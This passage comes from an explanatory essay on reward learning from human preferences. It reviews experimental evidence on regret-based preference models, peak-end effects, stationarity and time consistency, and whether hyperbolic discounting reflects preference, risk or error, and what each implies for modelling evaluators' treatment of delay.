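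Regret is still a sum over steps, so it is a smaller change than Preference Transformer, but it drops the assumption that evaluators count only what happens inside the clip. When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues replace the formula with the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. A sensible decision then has no regret even if it turns out badly, while a robot that crosses the road without looking has positive regret even if no car comes.

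Knox and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online, who learned to guide a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average penalty, measured by −log P as in reward training, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability of the observed choice was therefore about 57% under regret, 54% under partial return and 50% under guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's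 prospects improved more.

With large training sets, both the partial return model and the regret model produced near-optimal delivery routes. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The regret model also avoids a failure in tasks of varying length. If each step has a reward of −1 until the van arrives, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is never to arrive. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish the two reward functions under the partial return model, but they can under the regret model, because the optimal actions differ.

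The regret model is demanding because evaluators must recognise good play and the designer must estimate V for every candidate reward function during training. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies prepared in advance. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* lists this reliance on fixed policies as a limitation, and notes that alternatives tie reward learning to the agent's current policy or abandon the reward model. Knox and colleagues' subjects had also been taught the true rewards, which evaluators of a new task would have to supply themselves.

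### One score for a complete output

Designers usually score a language model's complete response as a single step, so the question of separability within the response does not arise. Knox and colleagues point out that γ then has no effect on the predicted choice, because the only reward has a weight of γ⁰ = 1. The same kind of model can fit an evaluator who weighed every paragraph equally or one who cared mostly about the last line. Models based on regret and on partial return also make the same predictions when comparing two finished segments with the same starting point and predictable steps, such as two answers to one prompt.

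Scoring whole responses still involves assumptions about time. Training on separately scored responses maximises their average score, which treats the value of each response as independent of the others. An assistant that opens every conversation with the same joke can score well each time and still irritate someone who uses it daily. Evaluators could score a whole conversation or a week of work instead, but some effects will always fall outside the scored period. Consequences that appear after scoring count only if the evaluator foresaw them.

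Long runs pose a further difficulty. A coding agent's ten-minute and ten-hour runs are scored on the same scale, and the formula doesn't lower the score for a longer wait. Evaluators have to do that themselves, and research on duration neglect suggests that many won't unless someone draws their attention to the time. A single score for a long run also gives very little information about each step. If an agent makes a bad change in the first hour and repairs it in the fifth, a high final score doesn't show whether the evaluator forgave the mistake or never noticed it.

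### Learning evaluators' mistakes as values

A model flexible enough to fit any judgement of a whole trajectory will also fit the mistaken ones. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer cold-water trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water, although they didn't test this. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to follow a bad experience with a milder one when stopping would be better.

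Doctors face a version of this problem, because prolonging a painful procedure with milder discomfort can improve how patients remember it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors. The question is still open, and a more recent article, *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, offers its own ethical analysis.

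Returning to a sum of rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a sum can turn a memory error into a worse objective than a more flexible model does. The two cold-water trials share their first 60 seconds, so a sum can explain why 22 of 32 choices favoured the longer trial only by giving its last 30 seconds a positive total reward, about 0.79 under the logistic rule. That treats sitting in water at 15 °C as pleasant, and an agent maximising the reward would prolong it indefinitely. If the model had instead learned the peak-end rule, the agent would gain nothing from a second extension, because the ending would already be mild.

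Evaluators are sometimes right to judge a trajectory as a whole. An evaluator who marks down a car speeding towards a wall is accounting for the likely crash, and one who counts backflips is applying the task's goal. Endings can also deserve extra weight. When the task is to write software, for example, people will use the final version.

Better questions could remove some of the errors. On average, the cold-water students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when choosing. Showing evaluators how long each run lasted, or collecting ratings during the run as well as afterwards, might therefore help. Scharbert and colleagues also found that wording alone changes the influence of peaks and ends.

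A designer could also build in a rule that adding a bad step never improves a trajectory's score. This rule would exclude the cold-water preference while still allowing rewards to depend on history. But it would be wrong for an agent that spends a tedious hour repairing damage it caused earlier, so the designer would first have to learn which unpleasant steps evaluators consider worthwhile.

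## What experiments find about stationarity and consistency

Economists and psychologists have tested for decades whether people's preferences are stationary, time-invariant and time-consistent, as a fixed γ requires. They usually ask people to choose between amounts of money they would receive themselves at different times.

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. As the delays shortened, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Kirby and Herrnstein concluded that the stationarity axiom is not appropriate in models of human choice.

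### Why a reversal on one day isn't a change of mind

These reversals violate stationarity, but they don't show that anyone would later abandon a patient plan. Suppose a student thinks any promised payment has a 10% chance of falling through, however long the wait. Today the student takes $100 in cash over $110 next week, because 90% of $110 is $99. Between $100 in week 4 and $110 in week 5, the student chooses the $110, since the two payments are equally doubtful. Kirby and Herrnstein found reversals of this kind. But if the experimenter arrives in week 4 with the money, the student may stop doubting and wait for the $110 as planned. Halevy gives such mistrust as one reason why choices could be time consistent without being stationary.

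Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, calls one-day reversals "hallmarks" of inconsistency and considers the field's reliance on them a critical shortcoming. He notes that Sayman and Öncüler (2009) found only three earlier studies that had followed choices over time: one about money for people addicted to heroin, one about films and one about snacks.

### Halevy's three lists

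Halevy designed an experiment to measure all three properties in the same people. He recruited first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who attended weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them no extra effort. Each student filled in three lists of choices between $100 and a payment one week later:

- *Now or next week*, answered in week 0: $100 at once, or a later amount in week 1.
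- *Week 4 or week 5*, also answered in week 0: $100 in week 4, or a later amount in week 5.
- *Now or next week again*, answered in week 4: $100 at once, or a later amount in week 5.

Each list had 12 lines, with the later amount rising from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The line where a student switched to the later payment shows how much they wanted for waiting a week. Switching at the same line on the first and second lists indicates stationarity, switching at the same line on the first and third indicates time invariance, and switching at the same line on the second and third indicates time consistency. A present-biased student whose preferences never changed might switch at $105 on the first list, $102 on the second and $105 on the third.

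The students knew from the start that they would choose again in week 4, and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. They couldn't see their old answers when they returned. They also filled in similar lists for $10, with similar results. In each tutorial, Halevy's assistants paid a few randomly selected students from the $100 lists and the rest from the $10 lists.

Of the 149 students who took the first part, 130 returned for the second. Halevy excluded ten who switched back and forth within a list and three who always chose the later payment, even when it was smaller. Forty-one of the remaining 117 gave the same answer on all three $100 lists, as a fixed γ predicts. Another 15 were time-consistent but not stationary, so 48% were time-consistent in total. That share rises to 60% if switching points $1 apart count as equal.

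The other 61 students changed their minds, but seldom in the way hyperbolic discounting predicts. Only 12 had time-invariant, non-stationary preferences, and only 3 of those were present-biased. Another 25 had stationary preferences in week 0 but gave a different answer in week 4. The remaining 24 violated all three properties.

In week 0, students wanted an average of $103.68 to wait from that week to the next and $104.21 to wait from week 4 to week 5, a difference small enough to be chance. In week 4, they wanted $104.92 to wait until week 5. They had become more impatient over the month, even though the delay was still one week.

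Halevy worried that students might have given matching answers to hedge against the coin toss. In a second experiment, in 2013, students knew only that there would be another part in five weeks. Payment depended entirely on their choices in that part. Of the 59 people analysed, 42% were time consistent, or 56% on the looser reading. Again, more people were stationary but changed over time (12) than were time-invariant but non-stationary (6), although 5 of those 6 were present-biased.

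In total, 8 of 176 people answered exactly as a present-biased person with unchanging preferences would. This probably understates the number of hyperbolic discounters, because one who answers a little carelessly can easily give answers that don't match exactly across lists, and so appear to violate all three properties. Carelessness could also make a consistent person look inconsistent.

Most of the inconsistent students became less patient than they had planned to be, 37 of 61 in the main experiment and 22 of 34 in the second. Neither majority is statistically distinguishable from an even split, but if both directions were equally likely, a combined split at least as uneven as 59 of 95 would occur only about 2% of the time.

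A shortage of cash could explain many of these cases. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 on offer in either week 0 or week 4, and only 4 gave the same answers both times. These 25 include 18 of the 37 who became less patient than planned. Without them, the consistent share rises from 48% to 55%. But a cash shortage can't explain every case, because 15 of the remaining students had stationary preferences and still changed their minds.

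### The same pattern among Nigerian farmers

Economics students in Canada are an unusual group, but Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, found nearly the same mixture in farming households in rural Nigeria. They gave 240 adults ten vouchers each to divide between two dates a month apart. Each voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one. The full amount was worth about three days' work. People first divided the vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and between two months and three months from now. Two months later, an interviewer returned unannounced, showed them their plan for the second pair of dates and let them revise it.

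The table counts any difference between two answers as a violation.

| Choices | Canada, main (117 people) | Canada, second experiment (59) | Nigeria (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and time consistent | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Stationary but not time consistent | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Time consistent but not stationary | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Neither | 31% | 37% | 24% |

The two middle rows would be empty if preferences were time-invariant and people answered without error. Between 35% and 45% of the people who changed their minds had stationary preferences in the first session, so questions asked on one day would have missed them. Between 12% and 44% of the people with non-stationary preferences kept to their plans, and the same questions would have wrongly classed them as inconsistent.

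Only 10% of the Nigerian participants violated both stationarity and consistency in the direction of present bias. Among all participants who violated both, the two violations often went in opposite directions.

Janssens and colleagues interviewed these households weekly about their finances, so they could test the cash explanation directly. They identified people who had little access to informal credit and whose household wealth had fallen by more than 80% between the two rounds. Of these, 47% had made stationary choices, or erred towards the future, and then shifted towards the earlier payment in the second round, compared with 18% of the other participants. A family that has lost most of its savings has good reason to want money sooner, even if its members have no bias towards the present.

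The experiment couldn't detect a bias that applies only to the present moment, because the earliest payment came the next day. But it shows that a researcher can mistake a change in someone's circumstances for a feature of their discount function.

### A national sample in Denmark

Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, reached a similar conclusion with a sample designed to represent the adult population. In autumn 2009 they asked 413 Danes to make 40 choices between a sooner payment and a later one, up to a year apart, and in 2010 they repeated this with 182 of them. The participants also chose between lotteries, which helped separate their impatience from how much they valued an extra krone. Without that correction, people who value each extra krone less than the last can look more impatient than they are.

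The average discount rate was 10.9% a year in the first round and 7.5% in the second. Average β, which is 1 when there is no present bias, was 1.002 in the first round and 0.989 in the second. The second value is statistically different from 1, but it implies a penalty of only about 1% on everything that isn't immediate. Harrison and colleagues estimated that 67% of Danes discounted at a roughly constant rate in the first round and 60% in the second. Only 28% kept roughly the same discount rate and β from one round to the next, and 32% were time consistent.

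Harrison and colleagues measured these shares less directly than Halevy did. People faced different delays in the two rounds, so the researchers inferred consistency from estimated discount functions instead of counting matching answers. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. The consistent share rises to 42% without corrections for who agreed to take part and who came back. If the model uses the standard theory of choice under risk instead of a more flexible one, the data no longer reject time consistency for the average person.

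Harrison and colleagues also point out that Halevy's one-week delay is too short to reveal present bias if people think of "now" as this week or this month. Their own experiment avoided this problem by using delays of up to a year, but they too found more evidence of instability over time than of present bias.

Other studies disagree about how stable people's patience is. Harrison and colleagues cite a review in which correlations between the same people's time preferences, measured on different dates, ranged from 0.004 to 0.75. Wiegand's dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also found through repeated measurement that the same person's discounting changed systematically over fairly short periods.

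Unstable preferences and hyperbolic preferences are different problems for a reward model. Replacing γ^t with 1/(1 + kt) and keeping k fixed accounts for people who treat near and distant delays differently, as long as they do so in the same way every day. It does not account for someone who is less patient in June than in March, and such changes were common in all three countries.

### Choices about money and choices about work

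Nearly all of this evidence concerns money, which people don't have to spend on the day they receive it. Sprenger explains that people's choices can therefore reflect the interest rate they face rather than their patience. For example, even a very impatient person who can borrow at 10% a year should accept an experimenter's offer of a 20% return for waiting, and borrow to spend today.

Some behaviour fits this account. In a *convex time budget*, people can divide a sum between two dates, and each dollar they move to the later date earns interest. Investors would put everything on whichever date pays more. Sprenger reports that most allocations in several laboratory studies followed this pattern, although an important minority of people split their money.

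In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) studied work because, unlike money, it can't be deposited in a bank. They recruited 102 Berkeley students for seven weeks of tedious tasks, each taking a little under a minute. The tasks were transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Students who finished the whole experiment received $100 in week 7, so the timing of the work didn't affect when they were paid.

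In week 1, the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each task they accepted for week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3. When week 2 arrived, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers, and a random draw determined which division they had to carry out. A present-biased person would plan to work in week 2 and then try to postpone some of that work when the week came. On average, the 80 students in the main analysis planned about 9% more tasks for week 2 than they chose on the day.

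The same people showed little present bias about money. Augenblick and colleagues asked them to divide $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with cash paid in the laboratory. For the 75 students with complete answers, the estimated β was 0.974. When the estimate was limited to the three-week delays, it was 0.988, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

Some students seemed to know that they would procrastinate. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues offered to raise from 10% to 90% the chance that a student's advance plan would count. When this commitment was free, 59% of the students accepted it, and those who had postponed work earlier were more likely to accept. However, few were willing to pay for it, and Sprenger notes that measured inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in demand for it.

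Halevy doubts that the contrast between money and work is real. The students were in a laboratory when they planned their work but online when they made their later choices, so the setting changed along with the date. The advance plan also had a 10% chance of counting, while the later choice had a 90% chance. Because people's allocations in convex time budgets are sensitive to risk, Halevy argues that the unequal chances alone could have produced the inconsistency. Augenblick and colleagues ran a replication with equal chances. According to Halevy, its gap between planned and later work was significant only at high interest rates.

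More recent work supports Halevy's point that risk matters, but not his suspicion that risk created the bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and again when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect. If that result holds, experiments that pick one of many choices at random may understate how much people postpone work.

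People can also postpone work without being present-biased, for instance because they underestimate how long it will take. Gibson, an economist at Williams College, distinguished between these explanations by showing people information about their own past choices. Their responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with this kind of optimism.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, depending mostly on whether the reward was money. Researchers had also modestly over-reported present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

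The timing of the "immediate" payment also influenced results in the money studies. Many experimenters delay it slightly so that collecting a payment is equally easy on every date, but this might remove the temptation they want to measure. *How Soon is Now?*, by Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), examines this possibility with 494 participants in Kenya by varying whether they received same-day payments right after the session or at the close of business. The researchers reported evidence of present bias for money.

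Work and other direct experiences are also imperfect measures. Harrison and colleagues note that people can offset them outside the experiment, by resting after a hard session or skipping a snack after eating the experimenter's ice cream. Still, β below 1 seems more plausible for unpleasant work that starts now than for money. One explanation of why people choose this way comes from the economists Enke, Graeber and Oprea, who attribute much hyperbolic behaviour to the difficulty of the choices.

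### From consumers to evaluators

Participants in these experiments chose for themselves, and had to wait if they chose the delay. A paid evaluator usually judges delays in an agent's task. If a recording shows a robot taking an extra minute to clear a table, the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the table. None of these experiments tests how people weigh delays of that kind, so applying their results to reward models requires some guesswork.

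Present bias is the least likely to carry over, because no step of a recorded clip, including the first, is more immediate to the evaluator than any other. Evaluators are more like the Berkeley students in week 1, who were dividing work between two future dates, than the same students in week 2. If this comparison is right, a fixed discount factor may describe evaluators better than it describes consumers.

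That would not justify any particular value of γ. At the Danes' average rate of 10.9% a year, a ten-hour delay reduces a reward's value by about 0.01%. At the rate of Halevy's students, who wanted $3.68 per $100 to wait a week, the reduction is about 0.2%. An agent with γ = 0.99 discounts by 1% per step. An evaluator who dislikes a slow run probably has reasons other than discounting, such as wasted computation or a missed deadline, and a designer could represent those as penalties in the reward.

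Some studies used delays as short as those in agents' tasks. Sprenger lists experiments lasting a few minutes in which people chose when to endure irritating noises or receive a drink, and these found inconsistency or its hallmarks. He worries that such short periods can't predict important economic decisions. The short periods are an advantage for reward models, but the participants still heard the noise or had the drink themselves.

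Users who rate an assistant are more like consumers than paid evaluators are. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight and then rates the result has personally waited for it. Their rating can reflect present bias and can change with their circumstances, as the Nigerian farmers' choices did. A reward model trained on ratings from both users and paid evaluators could therefore mix two different attitudes to delay.

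Paid evaluators have their own reason to be impatient, because reading a long transcript is immediate work. If they earn a fixed amount per comparison, they might skim the later parts or favour the shorter run. A reward model could then learn that late events matter little, when the evaluators only wanted to finish. A shortage of cash seems to explain many of the changes in Canada and Nigeria, but it shouldn't affect how someone rates a robot.

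Researchers could adapt Halevy's lists to test evaluators. On Monday, evaluators would choose between a rough report from an agent that day and a better one on Tuesday, and between a rough report on Thursday and a better one on Friday. On Thursday, they would make the second choice again. Half would choose for their own project and half for a stranger's, with the same pay and the same amount to read. If only the first group became less patient on Thursday, designers would have good reason not to copy consumers' present bias into a model of paid evaluators.

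## Whether hyperbolic choices show a preference, a risk or a mistake

Experimenters often find, as Kirby and Herrnstein did, that people discount near delays more steeply than distant ones. The three main explanations are that people care more about the present, that they doubt a delayed reward will arrive, and that they misjudge delayed rewards because these are hard to value. A designer who trains a reward model on such choices needs to know which explanation is right, because the model should copy a preference but correct for a mistake. If the choices reflect a belief about risk, the agent should replace that belief with better information when it has some.

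The explanations make different predictions. The "mistake" column describes one particular error, treating delays of different lengths as more alike than they are.

| Prediction | Preference | Risk | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount per month is lower for longer waits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People become more patient when both payments move into the future | Yes | Yes | No |
| People later abandon patient plans | Yes, unless resolute | No, if they update their beliefs | Only by chance |
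| The pattern also appears when nobody has to wait | No | No | Yes |
| People pay to restrict their later choices | Yes, if sophisticated | No | No |

### A constant risk of unknown size

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. Crows may eat them first. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they haven't come yet. If it is a constant λ, the fruit survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), and the bird should weight the fruit by that probability. This is exponential discounting with discount factor γ = e^(−λ).

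In 1998 Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, asked what happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose the bird considers low rates more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

The chance that the fruit survives until t is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible rates, weighted by these beliefs. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, restate the result for reinforcement learning:

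s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

Both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The second equals 1/(1/k + t), so

s(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic weight, which falls quickly at first because the hazard rate might be high. If the fruit is still there after a long time, the rate is probably low, so waiting a little longer adds little risk.

The same reasoning explains why such a bird, or a person, can keep to a plan. The reward's survival is evidence about the hazard rate λ. After the reward has survived for a time T, Bayes' rule multiplies the original beliefs by e^(−λT), which gives another exponential distribution with a smaller mean, k/(1 + kT). The person still discounts hyperbolically, but less steeply.

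The hyperbolic discounter from earlier, with k = 0.15 per week, narrowly prefers $110 in week 5 to $100 in week 4. If k describes a fixed taste, this person takes the $100 when week 4 comes. If k describes a belief about risk, four weeks without a broken promise reduce it to 0.15/1.6, or about 0.094. In week 4, the $110 due a week later is then worth $100.57, so the person waits as planned. The new weights are the original ones multiplied by a constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Some people in the Canadian and Nigerian experiments did keep to their plans despite non-stationary choices, as this account predicts.

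Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved more generally that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and also has a pure time preference is time consistent if and only if that preference is exponential, whatever the hazard. With an exponential preference, such a person looks less impatient about distant delays exactly when the hazard rate falls over time. Death is an awkward example because its hazard rises with age after childhood, although Halevy shows that the hazard people expect can still fall if they don't know how frail they are and learn by surviving. Promises are a better example, because someone who has kept a promise for a year will probably keep it for another week.

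Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's account can't explain people who start saving for Christmas in January and spend the money in summer. They are right that it doesn't explain abandoned plans. But they also argue that it predicts the opposite, a growing resolve to wait, and that claim is too strong. The ratio between the two weights never changes, so the plan shouldn't change either.

Their own explanation is that the date of a reward is uncertain. Suppose raspberries worth 100 are due on day 5 and blackberries worth 125 on day 10, and the bird can watch only one bush. At the start, the fruit has an 8% chance of ripening on each day before its due date, and the hazard rate from crows is 0.1 per day. The blackberries are then worth 72 and the raspberries 68. If neither has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are worth 91 and the blackberries 87, because the blackberries have lost much of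 their chance of ripening early. The bird should now switch bushes, although it discounts exponentially and its tastes haven't changed. So someone who abandons a patient plan may only be responding to new information.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's account into two testable assumptions: people's estimated chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and they value the reward at its size times that chance. Researchers can also test the account by removing the risk and seeing whether the pattern disappears. In the experiments described next, researchers told participants to assume that they would certainly receive hypothetical payments, and the participants' choices were still hyperbolic.

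### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

If people discount hyperbolically because delayed rewards are hard to value, they should make similar errors in equally hard problems that involve no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* with "atemporal mirrors". The mirror of "$42 in 12 months" is "$42 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking removes 4% of the remaining amount, and the experimenter immediately pays what is left. The correct value is 42 × 0.96¹², or $25.73, however patient someone is.

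The team asked 500 people online to value 18 delayed payments and their 18 matching mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of smaller amounts. Some people saw the delays first, and others saw the mirrors first. The mirrors carried a chance of a real bonus, while the delayed payments, up to seven years away, were hypothetical.

With mirrors, people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. With real delays, the annual discount implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. With mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, 86% as much. Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers and recovered the correct δ of 0.96, but they estimated β at 0.85 instead of the correct 1. A researcher would normally read that β as strong present bias, even though the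 mirrors involved no delay.

People who valued a mirror highly also tended to value the matching delayed payment highly, with a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for the number of months or steps. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is similar to the correlation between the same people's answers to identical questions about delay asked months apart.

*Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2022) explains how an exponential discounter could give hyperbolic answers. People who are unsure of a value move their answer towards a default, such as the middle of the scale. The table shows this for $100 when someone moves 30% of the way from the correct value to $50.

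| Times shrunk | Correct value | Answer | Implied loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.00 | $82.20 | 17.8% |
| 12 | $61.27 | $57.89 | 4.5% |
| 84 | $3.24 | $17.27 | 2.1% |

The true loss is always 4% per step, but the answers imply a steep discount at first and a shallow one later.

### Confident people and front-end delays

If this explanation is right, people who are sure of their answers should discount in a way that is closer to exponential. Enke and colleagues measured *cognitive uncertainty*, a person's own estimate of the chance that their choice was wrong for them. After each list of choices, the researchers asked participants how certain they were that they valued the later payment within the range their choices implied. One group of 645 people valued hypothetical payments. Another 500 chose between food delivery vouchers, each valid for a single week, and had a 25% chance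 of receiving one they had chosen. People reported some uncertainty in 75% of decisions about money and 83% of decisions about vouchers. When they saw the same list twice, they gave different answers 60% of the time.

As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the implied annual discount fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were uncertain about their decisions and by a factor of 2 when they were certain. When people were both certain and consistent, the decline was only a tenth as large as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the decline, and that confident people discount nearly exponentially.

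The estimated β was 0.87 for certain decisions, below the 1 that exponential discounting implies, and 0.72 for uncertain ones, although combining people with different discount rates may have distorted both figures. These results also show only a correlation between confidence and exponential choices. To test for a causal effect, the researchers gave 302 people harder versions of the questions, in which $40 might appear as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds for each list. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and choices became more hyperbolic. The time limit may have contributed as much as the arithmetic did.

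Enke and Graeber found that uncertain people were twice as likely as others to revise a decision in line with advice from professional economists. Someone who simply prefers early rewards would have little reason to do that.

These mistakes don't explain one pattern, however. Enke and colleagues kept the wait between two payments the same and moved both payments four or six months into the future, which economists call adding a front-end delay. This lowered the implied annual discount by 3 to 4 percentage points for real delays. For mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by 3.8 points. The effect of the front-end delay was no larger for uncertain people than for certain ones, and no larger on the harder questions. An error about the length of a wait can't produce this effect, because the wait is equally long in both questions.

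Some present bias may therefore be real, though much smaller than the fitted β suggests. The experiment can't show that it is a preference, because a front-end delay tests stationarity on a single day, and doubts about payment can also make choices violate stationarity. Such doubts seem unlikely for the vouchers, which appeared in people's accounts within ten hours whatever their valid dates.

### Are the mirrors a fair comparison?

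Most criticism of mirrors concerns Oprea's similar experiment on risk, which compared lotteries such as a 10% chance of $25 with mirrors that paid 10% of $25 for certain. People valued both in much the same way. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn reports that he and three colleagues re-analysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual biases for lotteries. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that this group's average valuations of mirrors still show the biases, and that the median summarises the data badly.

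Participants in the study of delays could have been confused too, but they probably didn't mistake mirrors for delayed payments. Enke and colleagues estimated β only from people who saw the mirrors first, before they knew that questions about delay would follow. Careless answers are harder to rule out. They would also fall closer to the middle of the scale and look hyperbolic, but a reward model shouldn't copy carelessness or honest errors.

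*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) challenges both kinds of evidence and cites the work on delay as an example. In its experiments, more than 4,000 people chose between lotteries. Low confidence often meant that people feared an unlucky result or found the options about equally good, rather than that they thought they had chosen badly. The resemblance between risky and riskless choices also weakened sharply among people who understood the tasks. Nobody has yet shown the same for choices about time, but the point about confidence applies to reward models. An evaluator who feels unsure about two clips may understand both perfectly and like them equally.

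Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people make the same errors in riskless tasks as in risky ones but denies that this refutes theories of how they choose under risk. A theory can describe choices accurately even when the choices are irrational. Likewise, the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt) may predict an evaluator's answers best and still be a bad description of what the evaluator wants.

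### Temptation, work and commitment

Defenders of the preference explanation can reply with evidence about work instead of money. The Berkeley students postponed some of their planned tasks when the day came to do them. Under Sozou's account, they would not have revised their plans, and random errors would have produced equally many revisions in each direction. However, the students could also have postponed tasks because they had been too optimistic about the work.

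Enke and colleagues suspect that choices about work and consumption are just as hard as choices about money, but say testing this will require new experiments. Enke and Graeber treat temptation and front-end delay effects as a separate class of behaviour that noisy thinking doesn't explain. So the mistake explanation is strong for the shape of the discount curve over months and years, but it doesn't rule out a pull towards immediate rewards.

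People's willingness to restrict their later choices is more direct evidence of such a pull. A sophisticated agent pays for a contract that enforces its plan, like the one in the gym example. Someone who discounts because of risk expects to follow the plan without a contract, and might want to stay free to respond to new information. Dasgupta and Maskin mention people who put their Christmas savings in accounts they can't easily draw on, and experiments in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to a larger, later reward.

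Most of the Berkeley students accepted a free commitment to their plans, but few would pay for one. Halevy also cites experimental evidence that demand for commitment is quite limited. Limited demand doesn't refute the preference explanation, because people who are naive about their future choices don't see that they need a commitment.

High demand for commitment wouldn't settle the matter either. Enke and colleagues cite research in which noise or confusion made people appear to want it. Researchers could check for this by also offering the opposite contract. Someone who wants help to work early should refuse a contract that forces them to work late, while a confused person might accept both.

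Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that work well in typical situations but mislead them in unusual ones. On this account, a pigeon that commits itself is correcting an urge that doesn't serve it. Demand for commitment would then show that a conflict exists, but the impatient urge could still be a mistake.

### Fitting a reward to the same answers

If an evaluator's answers match the table of discounted payments, a result worth 100 to them now is worth about 82 after a delay of one step, 58 after 12 steps and 17 after 84. Explaining these answers as a preference, a response to risk or a mistake leads to different reward models.

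If the answers express a *preference*, the designer should copy the weights of 0.82, 0.58 and 0.17. If they contain the *mistake* in the table, the evaluator's real weights are 0.96, 0.61 and 0.03. Copying the answers would then make the agent undervalue a result one step away and value the most distant result at more than five times its worth to the evaluator.

If the answers reflect *risk*, the result is worth 100 whenever it arrives, and each weight is the evaluator's guess at the chance that it will arrive. The agent should use the actual risk in its environment and update as it learns more. Fedus and colleagues showed that a policy has the same value whether the environment contains a hazard or the agent applies the matching discount. An agent that discounts for a risk its environment already contains therefore counts that risk twice. With k = 0.1, this reduces the weight of a reward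 ten steps away from 0.5 to 0.25.

An evaluator watching a finished clip should see little of this risk, because the clip shows that the late reward arrived. If they still mark the clip down for risk, they must be judging the decision to wait rather than the outcome.

When evaluators compare clips, careless answers move the choice shares towards 50% rather than towards the middle of a scale. Suppose attentive evaluators choose an early success over a late one 95% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.9 in partial return under the logistic rule. If 30% of answers are random, the share falls to 81.5% and the inferred gap to 1.5, so the late success looks better than it should. Enke and colleagues found that answers became more variable as delays grew longer. If this also happens with clips, the distortion will be largest for late events.

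The choices alone may not show which explanation is right. *The anatomy of choice* makes this point about risk, arguing that fitting a discount parameter to someone's behaviour can't identify the beliefs behind it. A designer could ask evaluators how likely they thought a delayed result was, or give them mirrors of their own task. In a mirror, two clips could display points at each step, with a stated rule that every step of delay removes 4%, and evaluators would pick the clip with the higher total. If their errors looked hyperbolic, the designer would have a reason to assume less discounting over short delays than their choices suggest, and to put less trust in their patience over long ones. But this correction would work only if evaluators made the same errors when judging real clips, and Bernheim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would.

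## What judgements can reveal about an evaluator's discounting

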